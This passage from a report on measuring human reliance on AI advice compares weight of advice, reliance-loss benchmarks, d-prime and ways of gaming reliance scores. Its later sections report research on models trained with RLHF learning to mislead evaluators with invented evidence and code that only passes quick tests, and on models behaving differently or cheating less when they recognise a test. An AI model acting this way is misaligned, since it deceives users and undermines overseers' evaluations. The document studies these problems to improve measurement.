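The city's system ranks last by one method and first by the other. The fitted weight depends more on cases where the advice was far from the initial answer, so a gap of 100 counts a hundred times as much as a gap of 10. Neither ranking is reliable with so few participants, but as with over-reliance rates, readers need to know which formula produced a figure. By contrast, truncating the weights or dropping cases with small gaps barely changed the averages.

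*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that people give less weight to advice that is very close to their own view or very far from it. Two equally accurate models could therefore get different weights because one model's advice is further from users' own views, and developers could exploit this to game the measure.

### What an average weight hides

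Even a carefully measured average weight of advice can mislead. In the earlier example, the person's and the AI's errors are independent, with standard deviations of 20 and 10. If everyone moves exactly halfway to the AI's answer, the average squared error is 125. If half the people copy the AI and the other half ignore it, their average squared errors are 100 and 400, or 250 overall. The average weight is 0.5 in both cases, but the average squared error is twice as large in the second.

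Real data can contain such mixtures. Love and colleagues report that Soll and Larrick found weights clustered around 0, 0.5 and 1. Someone who ignores advice 70% of the time and copies it 30% of the time has an average weight of 0.3, which is typical, but never compromises between the advice and their own estimate.

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) uses a dual-hurdle model, which treats advice-taking as two steps. People first choose whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move toward the advice. The model estimates the probability of each choice separately from the size of the compromise.

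Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data from Logg and colleagues and found that the algorithm label affected the initial choice but not how far people moved when they compromised. The national security professionals had low average weights, which hid the fact that they, like the online participants, were more likely to adopt advice outright if it carried the algorithm label.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) applied the same kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. An average from one task is therefore a poor guide to behavior in another.

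Other repairs avoid the ratio. Love and colleagues suggest plotting how far a person's answer moved against how far the advice was from their initial answer, and using the slope of the line as the weight. Advice close to the initial answer then causes no difficulty, and nothing needs to be truncated. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) use a multilevel regression, which estimates an average weight for the whole sample and a separate one for each person. They still find that people give more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's.

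Separate weights for each person would distinguish people who always copy advice from people who always ignore it, but not identify someone who does each half the time, because that person's slope would also be about 0.5. A dual-hurdle model can detect this pattern, but it requires answers that exactly match the advice or the initial answer. People seldom give exact matches on a sliding scale, so typed answers suit the model better.

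Developers should also report the average error before and after the advice, whichever method they use, to show whether people's answers improved. In the first part of the city experiment, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6. Liu and Sinchaisri caution that they had no comparison group without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from people thinking again. Love and colleagues checked for this by giving no recommendation in a fifth of their trials.

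### Which uses of language models produce a number?

People can ask a chatbot what a used car is worth, what salary to request, how long a project will take or how likely an event is. Weight of advice suits such questions if the user already has an estimate and someone can later find out the right answer. It doesn't suit every numerical question. If a medicine label lists 5 milligrams and a chatbot gives 50, the sensible response is to find out which is right, and a compromise of 27.5 could be dangerous.

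Ibrahim and colleagues note that weight of advice is the only common reliance measure that extends to numerical answers, so a developer testing price estimates or forecasts has few alternatives. Researchers have little experience using it this way. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of appropriate reliance mostly concern classification, where people accept or reject a label. Most conversations with language models also don't contain a single numerical recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model may argue for both sides of a choice or recommend neither, and that its influence can build up over several turns.

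Weight of advice doesn't fit some decisions about money either. A donation has no correct amount, so there is no best weight, and an adviser can argue for generosity without naming a sum. Comparing people who had advice with people who had none can still detect an influence on what they give. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants who discussed a donation with a language model or another person judged the models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But the final donation decisions of people advised by a model did not differ from those of people with human advice or no advice.

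Weight of advice measures only how much advice influences people who have seen it. In another part of the city experiment, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's forecast. They saw it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and 24.6% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 participants never saw it.

People may also consult more than one source. When Liu and Sinchaisri showed participants forecasts from both AI systems together, the fitted weights were 0.35 for the participant's initial answer, 0.37 for the city's system and 0.28 for the personal assistant. The assistant's weight was about half of the 0.55 found when participants saw only its forecasts.

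## Can a measure separate poor judgement from too much or too little reliance?

When a person with an AI does worse than the AI would alone, following all of its advice would have worked better, which suggests under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers who score such experiments in the usual way often conclude that the problem is over-reliance, because they find that most of the lost accuracy comes from people accepting wrong advice.

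The hypothetical model A from the earlier example shows the same contradiction. Its users' final answers are right 79.2% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone, so they seem to under-rely. But they agree with 44% of the incorrect advice and reject only 15% of the correct advice, which makes over-reliance look like the bigger problem.

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes two tasks, judging how often the AI is likely to be right and recognising the cases in which it is wrong. People who misjudge how often it is right follow too much or too little advice overall, and telling them its accuracy might help. People who fail to recognise the cases in which it is wrong follow the wrong pieces of advice, and may need better information about each case or more reason to study it.

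### Dividing up the lost accuracy

The framework treats a person's initial answer and the AI's advice as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. The calculation has five steps, which apply to the example as follows:

1. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. With two possible answers this is the switch rate, so it is 38.9% for model A and 72.6% for model B.
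2. The rational baseline is the best score available to someone who must always follow the AI or always ignore it. Here it is 80%, from always following.
3. The rational benchmark is the best score available to someone who decides case by case and makes perfect use of the available information. If that person could always tell who was right, they would score 94%, failing only when both recommendations are wrong.
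4. The same ideal person must now follow the AI exactly as often as the real users did, but can choose when. Model A's users switched 148 times. The ideal person would make all 148 switches to correct advice and score 84.8%. Model B's users switched 276 times, but only 240 corrections were available, so even the ideal person would have to give up 36 right answers and would score 90.4%.
5. Reliance loss is the drop from step 3 to step 4, and discrimination loss is the drop from step 4 to the users' actual score.

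| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 94% | 94% |
| Benchmark at the users' own reliance level | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Actual accuracy | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| Reliance loss | 9.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Discrimination loss | 5.6 points | 9.6 points |

The ideal person follows the AI in 240 of the 380 disagreements, or 63%. By this standard, model A's users under-rely and model B's users over-rely. Model A's users lose more by following too little advice than by following the wrong advice, which resolves the contradiction in their case.

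Guo and colleagues measure these losses in accuracy (or any other payoff) because distance from the ideal reliance level can mislead. For instance, if a person and an AI are both guessing, every reliance level gives the same score. They also divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark (14 points here) to compare different tasks.

### What could the user have known?

The 94% benchmark assumes perfect foresight, which no user has. It also gives no information beyond the counts behind RAIR and RSR. Model A's discrimination loss is twice its 28 switches to wrong advice, and model B's is twice its 48 missed corrections, because moving one switch from a case where the advice is wrong to one where it is right gains two correct answers.

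A benchmark that assumes perfect foresight can also be unfair to users. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical details, on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome treats following the advice as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart. With a perfect-foresight benchmark, the second case counts as poor discrimination instead of over-reliance, but it still counts against the user, even though following the advice was reasonable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that a definition of appropriate reliance has to allow for how little people know when they decide.

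At the other extreme, suppose users have no way to tell in any case whether they or the AI are right. The AI is right in 63% of disagreements, so the best policy is to follow it every time, which makes the ideal reliance level 100%. The benchmark falls to 80%, and model B's users under-rely. This assumption doesn't fit the example either. Model B's users accepted 80% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 60% of the incorrect advice, so they must have noticed some difference.

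Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Fok and Weld describe experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there. Suppose a similar clue sorts the 380 disagreements into two groups. The AI is right in 170 of the 200 cases in the first group and 70 of the 180 in the second. The best policy is then to follow the AI only in the first group.

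| What users can know | Best possible accuracy | Ideal reliance level | Model A: reliance loss, discrimination loss | Model B: reliance loss, discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is right in each case | 94% | 63% | 9.2, 5.6 | 3.6, 9.6 |
| Which group the case belongs to | 84% | 53% | 3.6, 1.2 | 1.7, 1.5 |
| Nothing | 80% | 100% | not applicable | not applicable |

With perfect foresight, poor discrimination seems to be by far model B's main problem. With the more realistic clue, its two losses are small and nearly equal, even though people's behavior is the same.

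A high over-reliance rate therefore doesn't show that users were careless. It is still evidence of harm, because acting on a wrong answer does the same damage whether or not the user could have spotted the error. To judge how serious the problem is, a developer needs a count of the errors that people act on. To judge what would fix it, the developer also needs a realistic benchmark for how many of those errors users could have spotted. If a model's errors carry no warning signs, urging users to be careful will achieve little, so the developer would have to make the model more accurate or have it show when it is unsure.

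Realistic benchmarks are hard to calculate. If cases differ in only a few ways, researchers can count who was right in each kind of case. But every hotel review or chatbot conversation is different, so Guo and colleagues calculate two limits. The upper limit assumes that every outcome can be known in advance. For the lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best policy for each group, and test it on data they set aside. In a follow-up, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a statistical model to predict the right answer from the available information, and this model needs similar checks. Even these methods may set too high a standard for users, since a computer can find patterns that no person would notice.

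### Three experiments, scored again

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments. Their main analysis uses the upper limit, so it tends to overstate how much better people could have done.

In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different kinds of help from an AI. Lai and Tan concluded that people did better, and accepted more advice, when the AI gave them more information. The reanalysis shows that always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every condition. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using the participants' own answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that a better score on a standard AI test shows that a model's answers are worth more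 on their own, but that its value as an assistant depends on what those answers add to what the person already knows.

Reliance loss was similar whether Lai and Tan's participants saw the AI's overall accuracy or a heatmap of influential words, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy figure. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure helped people recognise when the AI's judgement was better than their own. This explanation is hard to accept because the figure was the same for every review and couldn't show which of the AI's verdicts were wrong.

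Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations didn't improve people's scores, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. Making them more sceptical in general would therefore not have addressed the main problem.

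Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, and others answered first and could revise after seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. If that difference in reliance loss holds, the usual experiment, in which people answer first, makes their overall level of reliance look better than it would be in an ordinary chat, where they see the AI's answer before settling on their own.

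This last result is the weakest of the three. Nobody can tell for certain from a defendant's file whether that person will be arrested again, so perfect foresight is an especially poor standard here. Guo and colleagues say that the lower limit supports all their conclusions, but in their appendix the other group seems to have the advantage in reliance loss.

### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory separates the same two problems without a benchmark. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply it to cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Following correct advice is a hit, and following incorrect advice is a false alarm. With two possible answers, the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus RSR.

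The theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing, and that people accept it if it passes some threshold. Correct advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. D-prime measures how far apart they are, and response bias measures where people set the threshold:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. A d-prime of 0 means people can't tell correct advice from incorrect. Bias is positive when they tend to reject advice and negative when they tend to accept it.

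| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | D-prime | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

Model B's users accept advice more readily than model A's and are worse at telling good advice from bad. If model A's users lowered their threshold until they accepted 60% of wrong advice, as model B's users do, they would accept 86% of correct advice rather than 80%.

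*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a simpler alternative, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. This ratio is 2.5 for model A and 1.33 for model B, where 1 means no discrimination. But if model A's users lowered their threshold in this way, their ratio would fall to 1.44 without any change in their ability to discriminate. The ratio therefore rises with caution as well as with good judgement.

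The best threshold depends on how often the opposing advice is right and how bad each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. If both mistakes are equally bad, model A's users would do best with a bias of −0.64. They would then follow the AI in 76% of disagreements, and their accuracy would rise from 79.2% to 82.3%. Model B's users would do best by following the AI in 83% of disagreements, but that would raise their accuracy by only 0.2 points.

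Model B's users over-rely by the standard of perfect foresight, but given how poorly they tell good advice from bad, they should accept slightly more of it. This assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If giving up a right answer is about 1.7 times as bad as missing a correction, the best bias is zero for both models, and model B's users accept advice too readily.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how accuracy can improve without much change in discrimination. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict were right 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, were right 66.9% of the time.

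The fuller display raised agreement with correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, but it also raised agreement with incorrect advice from 56.2% to 64.6%. Applying the formulas to these rates gives a d-prime of 0.31 for the simple display and 0.38 for the fuller one, and a bias of −0.31 and −0.56 respectively. Participants gave no answers before seeing the advice, so the rates include some agreement that the advice didn't cause. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from people agreeing more often. With either display, participants would have done better by agreeing every time.

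### People who keep their own answers

Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and judging news headlines. When AI advice contradicted their initial answers, people adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected incorrect advice 80% of the time.

In the comparison procedure, the AI and one person answer separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure by combining answers that people had given without AI help. The last two rows of the table show the results of applying the formulas above to the average rates.

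| When the first person and the AI disagree | First person, after seeing the advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the AI when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Sides against the AI when it is wrong | 80% | 47% |
| D-prime | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Bias | 0.63 | −0.31 |

The second person was hardly better at siding with whoever was right, but sided with the AI far more often. This helped because the AI was right in roughly three-fifths of the disagreements. The procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the advice. On these averages, following the AI in every disagreement would have worked about as well as asking a second person.

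Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at discriminating between good and bad advice and also accept too little advice, and that the balance between these two problems varies by task. In Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so accepting more advice would have been enough to match the second-person procedure. On a set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their bias was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have closed the gap. This fits the LSAT result, where people and the AI were also about equally accurate. Discrimination matters most when neither party is clearly more accurate, but when an expert system advises beginners, accepting more of its advice may help them more.

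In these datasets, explanations didn't consistently improve discrimination or bias, and people who were better at the task didn't use advice in a systematically different way.

The 34% and 80% are based partly on estimates. For four of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues had no initial answers from the people who saw the advice, so they estimated the rates by comparing those people with a separate group. If everyone in the separate group already agreed with the AI, there was nobody to persuade, but the researchers recorded an acceptance rate of zero, which lowers the averages.

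### When d-prime can mislead

The comparison between models A and B depends on the formulas' assumption that correct and incorrect advice vary equally in how convincing they seem. If correct advice varied 1.3 times as much as incorrect advice, both models' results would fit users with the same ability but different thresholds, and the gap between 0.84 and 0.59 would not be evidence of a difference in judgement. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per model. Asking people how confident they are in each decision would help, because researchers could then calculate the two rates at several thresholds.

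Small numbers cause another problem. If someone accepts all or none of the wrong advice, z is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a common correction that adds half a case to the number of hits or false alarms and one to the total. Suppose a person at first disagrees with four pieces of correct advice and two pieces of incorrect advice, then accepts all four correct ones. With the correction, their d-prime is 2.25 if they accept neither incorrect piece and 1.28 if they accept one. A single decision therefore changes the score by almost four times the difference between models A and B.

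Pooling many people avoids this problem but can make them look like worse judges than they are. If every user has a d-prime of 1, but half have a bias of 1 and half a bias of −1, their combined hit rate is 62% and their false-alarm rate is 38%, which gives a d-prime of only 0.62. The d-primes in the second-person comparison may be too low for this reason. A developer could also mistake a split between trusting and wary users for a general inability to spot errors. Statistical models that estimate each person's threshold separately can reduce this risk, but they need several errors per person.

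Researchers also define "hit" differently. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of words shared a given theme, and a hit meant finding a theme that was present. Overall accuracy and d-prime didn't differ significantly between groups with different kinds of AI help. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme than people with no AI. Those who could explore the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people with no AI. Defining hits this way allows comparisons between people with and without AI, but it measures how they judge the task rather than the advice.

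Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, count correcting an error in the AI's work as a hit and changing something that was right as a false alarm. A positive bias in their measure means that people seldom challenge the AI, but in Berger and colleagues' measure it means that people seldom accept its advice. A reported bias of 0.4 could therefore mean that users are too trusting or too wary, depending on which definition was used.

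All these measures also require knowing which advice was correct, and that can depend on a scoring rule. Berger and colleagues include a study of headlines in which ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true ones. Like the original study, they counted "unsure" as incorrect, which lowered the AI's accuracy to 52%. People who kept their own correct view after such a reply therefore count as having rejected bad advice, even though ChatGPT had not judged the headline true or false.

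## How can each measure be gamed?

Gaming here means improving a score without helping users, intentionally or not. A developer that tests its own model usually chooses the questions, the errors and the participants, and each choice can raise or lower a reliance score. The wording of the model's answers can also change the score.

| Measure | How to improve the number without helping users | What would expose it |
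|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Use easy questions, which people and the model both get right anyway | A comparison group that never sees the advice |
| Switch rate, if a low one is the goal | Have the model avoid clear recommendations | Final accuracy, and a count of replies with no recommendation |
| RAIR | Make the model more persuasive about everything | RSR from the same test |
| RSR | Have the model hedge about everything, or plant crude errors | RAIR from the same test, and the model's own errors |
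| Weight of advice | Keep only questions where the advice is a moderate distance from people's likely guesses | Average error before and after the advice |
| D-prime | Plant errors that are easy to spot | The model's own errors, drawn at random |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Pick the most flattering benchmark afterwards | A benchmark chosen in advance |
| Final accuracy | Choose how often the advice is wrong, or recruit people who are weak at the task | Results at the model's normal error rate, with the usual participants |

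Most of these ways of gaming the measures are possibilities inferred from how the measures are calculated. Experiments have shown that wording alone can change how much people rely on a model, and one disputed experiment suggests that ordinary model training can make people accept more wrong answers. None of the studies below shows a developer deliberately manipulating a reliance score.

### Easy questions and vague answers

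Easy questions inflate the agreement rate because people and the model each reach the right answer on their own. Model A's agreement rate in the running example is 76.8%. If the developer switches to questions that people and the model each get right 95% of the time, the rate rises to 93.8%, even though users respond to disagreements as before.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, show how often people's answers can match an AI's even when they never see its advice. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them were shown answers from a fictional AI search engine. People who saw its answers without any expression of uncertainty gave the same answer 80.9% of the time. People who saw no AI answers still gave the same answer 58.4% of the time. A developer that reports an agreement rate should also report the rate for people who didn't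 see the AI's answers.

A model can lower the switch rate, and so seem to reduce over-reliance, by recommending nothing. Suppose that in half of all disagreements, model B discusses both options without choosing one, and its users keep their initial answers. The switch rate falls from 72.6% to 36.3%. Final accuracy also falls, from 80.8% to 75.4%, because users lose 96 corrections and avoid only 42 new mistakes.

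Declining to choose is sometimes honest. To show that it is, the developer could report whether the model declines mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

### Why RAIR and RSR need each other

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Someone who decides by tossing a coin averages 50% on both. None of these people is judging the advice, and in each case the two figures add up to 100%. Model A's figures add up to 130% and model B's to 120%, so both models' users show some judgement.

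A developer that reports only RAIR can improve it by making the model more insistent, and one that reports only RSR can improve it by making the model sound doubtful. Readers also need both figures to see when a well-meant change has a one-sided effect. In *Adjust for Trust*, for example, making people pause before they answered reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

Reporting RAIR and RSR together doesn't prevent gaming if the planted errors are unrealistic. If half of the errors are absurd, such as a dose of 50 tablets, and users always reject those, model B's RSR rises from 40% to 70% while its RAIR stays at 80%. Its d-prime rises from 0.59 to 1.37, which is higher than model A's, although neither model B nor its users have changed.

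The remedy is to use the model's own mistakes, drawn at random from its answers to questions that the people training it have never seen. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, experts have to grade about 2,000 answers to find 100 errors, or about 10,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues used real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, including real mistakes, and made only small edits apart from adding hedges. But they chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong, and a developer with the same freedom could choose the mistakes that are easiest to catch.

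### Distances, benchmarks and participants

People discount advice that is very close to their own estimate or very far from it, so a developer could run a pilot to see what people usually guess, then keep only the questions where the model's estimate is moderately far from that guess. The average weight of advice would rise without anyone's estimates becoming more accurate. Reporting the average error before and after the advice addresses this problem. A model can also go unscored on a question by giving a wide range instead of a number, which can be dealt with by counting the questions that produced no usable number.

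Model B's discrimination loss was 9.6 points or 1.5 points, depending on the benchmark. Either benchmark may be defensible, but a developer that chooses after seeing both results will be tempted to pick the one that gives the smaller loss.

Final accuracy is harder to fake, but the improvement over people working alone depends on who those people are. Model A raises accuracy by 9.2 points, from 70% to 79.2%. If the developer instead recruits people who are right only half the time on their own, the same RAIR and RSR produce an improvement of 18 points. A new model tested on weaker participants could therefore look more helpful than the old one when it is no better.

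### How much wording alone can do

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a scripted AI that was right on half the puzzles and described its confidence as high, medium or low. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when high confidence went with correct advice and low confidence with incorrect advice, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed.

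The paper gives the ratio of failures to successes at each confidence level. These ratios correspond roughly to the following rates:

| AI's stated confidence | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 68% |
| Medium | 41% | 93% |
| Low | 14% | 88% |

A model that always expressed low confidence could therefore have an excellent RSR even though its users ignored nearly everything it got right. At the running example's accuracy levels, its users would get 71.7% of answers right, barely more than the 70% they get right alone. If the model expressed high confidence only when it was right and low confidence only when it was wrong, they would get 83.9% right, but the RSR would be 88% in both cases.

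These rates only roughly show the effect of confidence. Fregosi and colleagues gave each puzzle the same confidence label for every participant, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles rather than the labels. That might explain why RSR was highest at medium confidence.

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random which answers to hedge. They also registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. In one group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Agreement with the AI fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, and the share of correct final answers rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

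Hedges placed at random improved accuracy even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Checking was worthwhile because half the AI's answers were wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly send people to check correct answers. A developer could therefore score well by hedging at random on a test where the AI is often wrong, and then release a model whose hedges waste users' time or are ignored once users learn to skip them.

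People can also respond to wording that has nothing to do with certainty. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' *REL-A.I.* (2024), participants saw a trivia question and the opening words of an AI's answer, but not the answer itself. They chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up later. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The effect is small, but a greeting doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, so any extra reliance it produces will include reliance on wrong answers.

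Zhou and colleagues also found that people relied less on a moderately confident phrase when the AI had otherwise sounded very certain than when it had usually sounded unsure. The effect of a hedge therefore depends on the answers around it, so a realistic test has to use the wording users will see, with hedges as frequent as in ordinary use.

### When training rewards approval

A developer can also end up with a misleading model without trying to game anything. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters miss some errors, this process can reward convincing mistakes.

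*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. People judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per reading question, and ten students had ten minutes per program.

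| Task, and what the training rewarded | Change in approval of all answers | Approval of wrong answers before RLHF | Approval of wrong answers after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: arguments like those that convinced earlier judges | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: answers like those that chatbot users prefer | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

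After training, evaluators gave the models higher approval ratings, although the models' accuracy barely improved. Evaluators also approved more wrong answers, which is much the same as agreeing with incorrect advice, so training made a reliance measure worse. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they spent at least as long on the answers given after training. When it was wrong, the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the quick tests evaluators tried.

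Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. For more than 85% of the questions, the model in training received too little of the passage to work out the answer. Training could still teach it to sound convincing, but gave it little chance to learn to answer correctly.

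Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text, switched to a newer model and repeated the training for one of the two reading setups. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its prompts had also been cut short. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole passage either. That is a reasonable motive for the design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

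The corrected result is reassuring for ordinary training, where the reward model usually has access to the material a question is about. It is less reassuring for a developer that wants to train a model on reliance scores. Researchers choose questions for reliance tests that participants can't easily answer alone, so participants are in much the same position as a reward model without access to the passage. Training a model to raise its RAIR would reward it for persuading people who can't check what it says.

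Wen and colleagues found that a model misled people far less often when trained directly on correctness. Developers should therefore train for accuracy and use reliance tests only to check the result. They should also collect new errors after each round of training, because training can change what a model's errors look like as well as their number.

Other evidence supports the concern that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language. Chandna and colleagues accept that this can happen, and say it already has in products trained on user feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April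 2025 that had become excessively flattering. These cases concern approval and flattery, and don't show how often users acted on wrong answers.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that test awareness shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which telling Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

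None of these results concerns reliance, but a model that detected a reliance test might hedge more than usual or check its answers more carefully. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing participants answers the model has already given in ordinary use. If the test needs a live conversation, they can compare how often the model hedges in the test and in ordinary use.

### Simulated users

Testing every new version of a model on hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so developers may be tempted to have another language model play the user. Anthropic has run an influence test on simulated targets, with inconclusive results. In a reliance test, the simulated user has to accept and reject advice at about the same rates as a person.

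Wang and Hu (2026) checked this in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* by giving language models the task from *REL-A.I.* The table shows how often people and three of the models relied on an AI's answers to college mathematics questions.

| How the AI's answer begins | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
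| Doubtfully | 15% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Two of the models rejected almost everything and the third accepted almost everything. Larger models did better when the researchers calculated the probability of each choice instead of asking for a decision, but even the best was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. That model's estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points.

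These are small or old open models, and Wang and Hu could compare them only with average human results. A current model might match people better, but a developer would have to show that before using it as a substitute.

Studies of other tasks suggest that simulated users are easier to please than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the AI more favourably. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, many real users left out symptoms that the model needed to know. A test using simulated patients who list every symptom would miss that problem.

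Developers can also improve a score through their choice of simulator. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were also least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer relying on them could miss problems that affect those groups most.

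*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) also found that GPT-4o couldn't accurately simulate human participants' behaviour, in a smaller study of 30 people. Simulators may still be useful for finding faults in a test or choosing which versions of a model to try on people. A developer that publishes a simulated result should label it as simulated and name the model that simulated the user.

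### Fixing the rules before the test

Many of these problems arise because a developer can make choices after seeing the results. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, prevents much of this. The plan for a reliance test should state how the researchers will choose questions and errors, which formula they will use for each rate, and which responses they will discard. Model A's over-reliance rate was 44%, 20% or 7.4% depending on the formula, so the figure would be nearly meaningless if the developer chose the formula after seeing the results.

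If a developer could choose the rules for discarding responses after collecting the data, it could try several sets and keep the one that made its model look best. Online studies often have to remove careless participants and bots, and the exclusions can be large. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 complete responses (38%), using five criteria they had published in advance.

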